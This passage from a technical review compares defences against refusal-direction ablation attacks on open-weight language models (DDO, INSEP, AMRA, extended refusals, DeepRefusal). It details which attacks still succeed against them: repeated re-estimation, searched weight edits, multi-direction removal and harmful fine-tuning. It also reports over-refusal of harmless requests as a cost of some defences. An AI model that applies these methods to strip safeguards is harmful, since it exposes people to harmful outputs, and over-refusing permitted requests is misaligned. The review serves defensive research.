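| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Attack success barely changes up to p = 0.3, then collapses by p = 0.5. Because training ablates a layer and token combination only when Q and M are both 1, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the share of combinations ablated from 9% to 25%. Further ablation adds little protection but much more over-refusal. A developer who set p slightly too low could lose nearly all the benefit and would not notice from the no-attack results, because every version gave harmful answers to less than 1% of requests there.

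Ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests when the direction was recomputed during training, as ReFAT does. The developers found the recomputed directions unstable. But prefilling also succeeded on 76.2% of requests to this version, compared with 3.0% after training with harmful openings and no ablation. Recomputing the direction shouldn't remove protection against prefilling, so the run may have failed for another reason and is weak evidence against ReFAT's approach.

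DeepRefusal lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, although refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27. The developers report that DeepRefusal only slightly reduced Llama-3's score on the mathematics test GSM8K, while circuit breakers reduced it from 75.44 to 42.84. However, the paper lists identical GSM8K and MMLU scores for the circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3 and Mistral, so the Llama-3 figures are probably a copying error.

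DeepRefusal's developers ablated activations and did not edit weights. If they removed the single direction at every layer and position, the 0.2% on Llama-3 should also hold for the full weight edit along that direction. They didn't try repeated re-estimation or searched edits, which had defeated a ReFAT version of the same model that resisted ordinary ablation. Brugere and colleagues left DeepRefusal out of their evaluation, but its code is public, so others could run these attacks without rebuilding the method.

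## Defences that make the direction harder to estimate

ReFAT, LAT, ART and DeepRefusal train a model to stay safe when an attack disturbs its refusal signal, but they don't stop an attacker from computing a new refusal direction on the finished model. If attacks using that new direction defeat these defences, a developer might do better to make the direction hard to estimate.

Extended-refusal fine-tuning, refusal aliases (AMRA), Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) and INSEP all make the refusal direction harder to estimate, and their results partly support the explanation. DDO held up well when the attacker estimated the direction once, but much less well when the attacker estimated it repeatedly. On an INSEP model, ablating the estimated direction had almost no effect. Ablating another direction also had almost no effect, even though that direction still separated harmful from harmless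 prompts almost perfectly. A direction that separates the prompts therefore doesn't necessarily control refusal, and an attacker needs one that does.

### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that chat models are easy to abliterate because they refuse in short stock phrases, which would concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal opens with a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

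The attack used fresh directions, estimated on each fine-tuned model at every layer and at several token positions. It kept the edit that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The test used 550 harmful questions from CatQA. Each cell in the first two result columns gives the original model's figure after the edit, followed by the extended-refusal model's. The last column gives the extended-refusal model's accuracy before and after the edit.

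| Model | Refusal after the edit (%) | Coherence after the edit (%) | MMLU, extended refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 → 92.7 | 100 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 → 90.9 | 100 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 → 96.7 | 100 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B is the most convincing case, because the edited model still refused and kept nearly all its coherence and general knowledge. The edit lowered the other two models' MMLU scores by about 5 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the original models, so an attacker would at least end up with a worse model.

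The refusal column comes from a judge that sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an edited model that wrote the neutral overview and never declined could count as refusing. That answer might well be harmless, but the edit would have removed the refusal and left only the tendency to start with an overview.

The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts. Ordinary refusal training alone can make ablation less effective, as it did on Gemma in ReFAT's original test, so the effect of longer refusals is hard to separate from the effect of extra training.

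Even if the length is what helps, it may not work by spreading refusal over more directions. A model trained this way begins its answer with an overview, so it isn't about to refuse at the end of the prompt, where the attacker measures activations. The estimate might miss a decision the model makes some tokens later. Brugere and colleagues' survey of how earlier defences were evaluated lists only one kind of attack for this method, no comparison with competing defences, and no measure of over-refusal.

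### Replacing the refusal signal with an alias

AMRA changes the signal instead of the wording. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write a random vector, the alias, wherever they would have written along the refusal direction. In the simplest version, a matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

where r is the refusal direction and a is the alias. A block that would have written 4 units along r now writes 4a instead. Later layers can't interpret the alias, so AMRA also corrects the matrices that read from the stream. It runs the same prompts through the model with and without the first change, then computes the low-rank correction that brings each reading matrix's outputs closest to the original ones. Neither step involves fine-tuning.

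An alias is random but the same for every prompt, so recomputing the difference in means finds the moved refusal direction just as easily. Suppose the original direction is r = (1, 0, 0) and its alias is a = (0, 1.2, 1), and a block writes (4, 1, 0) on an average harmful prompt and (1, 1, 0) on an average harmless one. After the edit, it writes (0, 5.8, 4) and (0, 2.2, 1). The difference between the two outputs changes from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3.6, 3), which is 3a.

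An alias isn't necessarily weaker than the direction it replaces. With the settings Truong chose for Llama-3-8B, a typical alias has a length of about 1.6, compared with 1 for the original direction. If AMRA works, it is probably because each matrix has its own alias, so the signal points in different directions at different depths and no single direction covers them all.

Simpler edits of this kind have failed. When Muhamed and colleagues rotated the refusal direction of Llama-3-8B by a fixed angle, ablation along a re-estimated direction succeeded on 68% of requests. When they added a decoy in fixed proportion to the refusal signal, the same attack succeeded on 92%. They didn't test AMRA, which is more complicated than either edit because it corrects the reading matrices.

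Truong reports a refusal score instead of a percentage, and higher scores mean more refusal. Each cell gives the score before and after weight orthogonalization, using a direction re-estimated on the defended model.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10.03 → 5.69 | 7.12 → −16.01 |
| AMRA | 10.24 → 7.85 | 7.20 → −1.31 |

On Gemma, AMRA prevented most of the drop, but Truong takes the negative score to mean that the attack still partly succeeded. By that reading, the undefended Llama-3 was still refusing after the edit, although ablation made the same model answer 85.1% of harmful requests in Muhamed and colleagues' test. The attack on Llama-3 was probably weak, so a gain of 2.16 points against it is hard to interpret. Truong also reports attack success rates, but they are 2% for both undefended models, so they seem to describe the models before the edit.

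AMRA reduced Llama-3's general ability only slightly. On Gemma, where the defence replaced four directions per matrix instead of one, accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

Brugere and colleagues rebuilt AMRA and ran it on seven of their eight models, leaving out Phi-4, which merges three of the matrices that AMRA edits separately. At default settings, AMRA's composite score was higher than the undefended model's on three models and lower on four. On Gemma-2-2B, mean harm was only 0.007, but 81% of the answers were incoherent. AMRA looked more like a working defence on Llama-3.2-1B, where it lowered mean harm from 0.600 to 0.385 and left 98% of answers coherent.

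AMRA did much better with better settings. The best of 100 versions on Qwen2.5-7B had a composite score of 0.743, compared with 0.503 for the undefended model, and its harm score stayed at or below 0.025 under all five attacks. However, 12% of its answers were incoherent, it refused 16.5% of harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 78.6% to 70.8%. Harm also fell from 0.101 to 0.007 under prefilling, which doesn't use a direction. Hiding the direction can't explain that drop, so some of AMRA's apparent protection probably comes from making the model more cautious or damaging it.

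### Planting a decoy

DDO leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger signal beside it. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes a number from the residual stream and adds that multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Muhamed and colleagues take over one neuron in each of several layers, choosing neurons that normally write little. Each one reads a, the component along the refusal direction, and writes

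sβa²σ(βa) u

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, s and β are adjustable strengths, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1.

When s and β are both 1, a harmful prompt with a = 3 produces a decoy of about 8.6, and a harmless prompt with a = 1 produces one of about 0.7. The two prompts differ by 2 along the refusal direction but by 7.8 along the decoy direction u, so the attacker's difference in means points mostly along u. No fixed linear map could produce this decoy, because it grows roughly with the square of a.

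Gradient descent optimizes u while the original weights stay frozen. Each training step simulates the attack by estimating a direction on the current model, ablating it and penalizing any change this causes in the model's outputs. Other loss terms preserve refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to harmless ones. Another favours a refusal word as the first token, since the model could otherwise open with "Sure" and decline only later. Training needs 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and takes about two minutes on one data-centre GPU, not counting the search for good settings.

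Muhamed and colleagues also prove a bound on how closely the attacker's estimate can match the refusal direction. Write the difference in means as a decoy of length D plus a remainder of length ρ, and let ρ_R be the length of the remainder's part along the refusal direction. If D is greater than ρ, the cosine c between the estimate and the refusal direction satisfies

|c| ≤ ρ_R / (D − ρ)

The decoy is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so only the remainder contributes to the numerator of the cosine between the whole vector and the refusal direction. The remainder has length ρ and can cancel at most that much of the decoy's length D, so the whole vector is at least D − ρ long. If the decoy has length 12 and the remainder has length 2, with a refusal part of 1, the cosine is at most 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1. Ablating a direction with that cosine removes 1% of a pure refusal signal. If the decoy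 has length 3 instead, the bound is 1/(3 − 2) = 1, which rules nothing out because no cosine exceeds 1.

A small cosine alone does not guarantee that refusal survives. The attacker's estimate is the direction of the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so if the decoy is at full strength when the attack runs, ablation removes that whole difference, including the 1 unit along the refusal direction. Refusal is more likely to survive if the decoy is weaker during the attack than it was during the estimate. For example, ablation in early layers might stop the decoy neurons from firing by removing the signal that triggers them. A later block could then write a refusal signal without the decoy, and ablation would leave 99% of that signal.

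This may be why training against a simulated attack matters so much. On Llama-3-8B, random decoys perpendicular to the refusal direction left attack success at 72.3%, while trained decoys reduced it to 1.8%.

### DDO under stronger attacks

The results on Llama-3-8B come from two versions of DDO. One has a single decoy neuron per layer. The other has eight groups of neurons that respond to slightly different directions, so the decoys vary more from prompt to prompt.

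| Attack | Version of DDO | ASR, undefended (%) | ASR, DDO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of ablation | Single decoy | 85.1 | 1.8 |
| Searched weight edit | Single decoy | 88.7 | 18.0 |
| Repeated re-estimation, highest of eight rounds | Eight groups | 73 | 65 |

The single-decoy version complied with 91.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model, and scored half a point lower on MT-Bench. Under the searched edit, its rate was 18.0%, far below ReFAT's 85.3%, though RepBend did better at 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues also built a version with extra edits meant to resist the search, but it did much worse, at 58.7%.

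DDO's resistance to the first round of ablation looks genuine. The eight-group version gave no harmful answers after that round and scored 7.96 on MT-Bench, so its answer quality did not collapse as ReFAT's did at the same stage.

Repeated re-estimation then weakened the defence. Attack success reached 28% in the third round and 65% in the fifth, while MT-Bench fell to 7.09 and then 6.17. If the attacker requires a score of at least 7, the capability-constrained attack success rate is 28%, compared with 73% for the undefended model. If the attacker accepts a score of 6, it is 65%. DDO therefore makes the attacker give up some answer quality, and it fails much as one would expect if the attacker needed only a better estimate. The overlap bound doesn't cover this attack, because each round changes the difference in means to which the bound applies.

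More data didn't help the attacker. Attack success on the single-decoy version stayed between 6% and 12% with between 32 and 1,024 prompts of each kind. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not the systematic error the decoy causes. Removing more directions at once raised attack success on this version from 4% with one direction to 29% with eight and 79% with 32, almost the same as the undefended model's 80%. Muhamed and colleagues don't report answer quality after this attack, and removing 32 directions from every layer could do a lot of damage.

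Spreading the decoys over several directions should help against such attacks, but it makes each decoy weaker. If the total strength is fixed at B, each of k equal decoys has a strength of B/√k. With B = 12, four decoys would each have a strength of 6, and the bound in the earlier example would rise from 0.1 to 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25. In one test, using four decoy neurons per layer instead of one raised attack success from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed 16.

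The 5% is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, where removing 16 directions from a single-decoy design that appears nearly the same succeeded on 39% of requests. The benefit of spreading the decoys is therefore uncertain.

Muhamed and colleagues protected 13 models with DDO, and one round of ablation succeeded on less than 10% of requests for each model. They report results for the searched edit and repeated re-estimation of the direction only on Llama-3-8B.

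### Training away the separation

INSEP tries to leave the attacker with nothing to estimate. Brugere and colleagues fine-tune a model to reduce its separability, which they define as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless prompts along the difference-in-means direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. If the averages are 4 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the separability is 9/1 = 9. Shrinking every activation to a tenth of its size gives averages of 0.4 and 0.1 and variances of 0.005, and the ratio is still 9.

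The model therefore has to bring the averages together or spread the prompts out. Both happened in Llama-3.2-1B, where the gap between the averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09 and the standard deviation within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33, averaged over four training runs.

Each training step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. It recomputes the direction on this subset and lowers the separability at the layer where it is highest. Moving the signal to another layer or rotating it can't satisfy this objective for long, because the next step would target the signal in its new layer or direction.

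A model could also lower its separability by ceasing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Three further losses work against that, and with the default weights the total is

L = 4d/d₀ + 4L_refuse + 2L_comply + 2L_prefill

where d₀ is the separability before training. L_refuse is low when the model still gives the original model's own refusals to harmful prompts, and L_comply does the same for the original's answers to harmless ones. Training leaves out any prompt that the original model handled wrongly. L_prefill is the protection against prefilling that the same group also tried adding to ReFAT.

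These behavioural losses account for much of INSEP's benefit. Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the separability loss and with randomly chosen prompts and layers. This reduced the method to little more than refusal training with a check on helpfulness.

| Harm on Qwen2.5-7B | Undefended | Behavioural losses only | Full INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain edit | 0.801 | 0.430 | 0.052 |
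| Affine edit | 0.576 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| Several directions | 0.197 | 0.448 | 0.076 |
| Searched edit | 0.847 | 0.381 | 0.076 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Average | 0.504 | 0.262 | 0.056 |

More than half of the drop in average harm occurred without any attempt to reduce separability, but reducing it still made a large difference against the plain edit, the searched edit and the removal of several directions. This comparison is good evidence that the separability loss has an effect that ordinary refusal training doesn't. The same group's test of ReFAT lacked this kind of control.

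Across all eight models, mean harm was 0.083 with INSEP and 0.499 without a defence. INSEP worked least well on Mistral-7B, where harm still reached 0.318 under the plain edit and 0.373 under the affine edit. On Phi-4, harm was very low, but the model refused 21.7% of harmless requests, up from 10.3%.

### Separating prompts is not controlling refusal

Brugere and colleagues tested whether INSEP had removed the signal it targets by measuring how well different directions distinguish new harmful prompts from new harmless ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

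They compared the difference-in-means direction with a whitened direction, which accounts for how much the prompts vary. Suppose the two groups differ by only 0.1 along some axis, but prompts within each group vary by about 0.01. The axis separates the groups almost perfectly, yet it adds almost nothing to the difference in means. Whitening gives such an axis more weight. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, with the harm score after an edit that removes each direction.

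| Direction | AUC, undefended | AUC, INSEP | Harm, undefended | Harm, INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Whitened | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.395 | 0.036 |

With INSEP, the direction an attacker would normally estimate separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance. The whitened direction still separated them almost perfectly, but removing it didn't make the model comply either.

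As in the undefended model, the whitened direction probably reflects what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse, so a direction can separate prompts without controlling refusal.

Abu Shairah and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2 also fit, although the researchers interpret them differently, attributing their models' robustness to the distance that remains between the average harmful and harmless activations after the edit. But after the edit, the original model had a larger distance than the extended-refusal model (83 compared with 61) and refused far fewer harmful questions (20.7% compared with 92.7%). Distances in two differently trained models aren't strictly comparable, but a large distance clearly didn't make the original model refuse.

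High separability is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can remove refusal, but an AUC of 0.5 along one direction doesn't prove that a model is safe. The INSEP model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so it must distinguish them somehow, and its refusals may depend on a direction that neither estimate found.

On the INSEP models, the difference in means still picks up something consistent, but removing it has little effect on refusal. Estimates from separate sets of prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, down from 0.99 on the undefended model.

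### Attackers outside the tests

INSEP's evaluation does not include an attacker who optimizes a direction for its effect on refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models. This is the obvious next test. If such an attacker found a direction that removed refusal, INSEP would have hidden the direction from one estimator without changing how the model refuses.

Brugere and colleagues tried other ways to improve the estimate on Llama-3.2-1B. When the attacker estimated the direction from prompts unlike those in INSEP's training data, the AUC rose to 0.65, but harm was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Letting the attacker choose among the last five token positions worked better, raising worst-case harm to 0.328, because the default training covers only the last position. Training on all five positions reduced this to 0.133 but took more than three times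 as many steps. Of the five main attacks, removing several directions produced the most harm under INSEP on four of the eight models, which also suggests that INSEP's remaining weakness lies outside the single difference in means.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the papers that proposed them. Brugere and colleagues tested AMRA but not extended-refusal fine-tuning, and DDO came out after their evaluation. DDO and INSEP were therefore never compared under the same attacks, and INSEP's scores don't include the repeated re-estimation that was most effective against DDO.

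These defences also protect only the weights a developer applies them to. Truong stresses that AMRA is useless if an attacker can get the original model, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the original. The original weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are already public, so the tests are best read as showing what a developer could do before releasing a new model.

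Harmful fine-tuning, which defeated ART on Llama-3.2-1B, doesn't require an estimate of the refusal direction. In the same test, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.716 with AMRA, hardly below the undefended model's 0.727.
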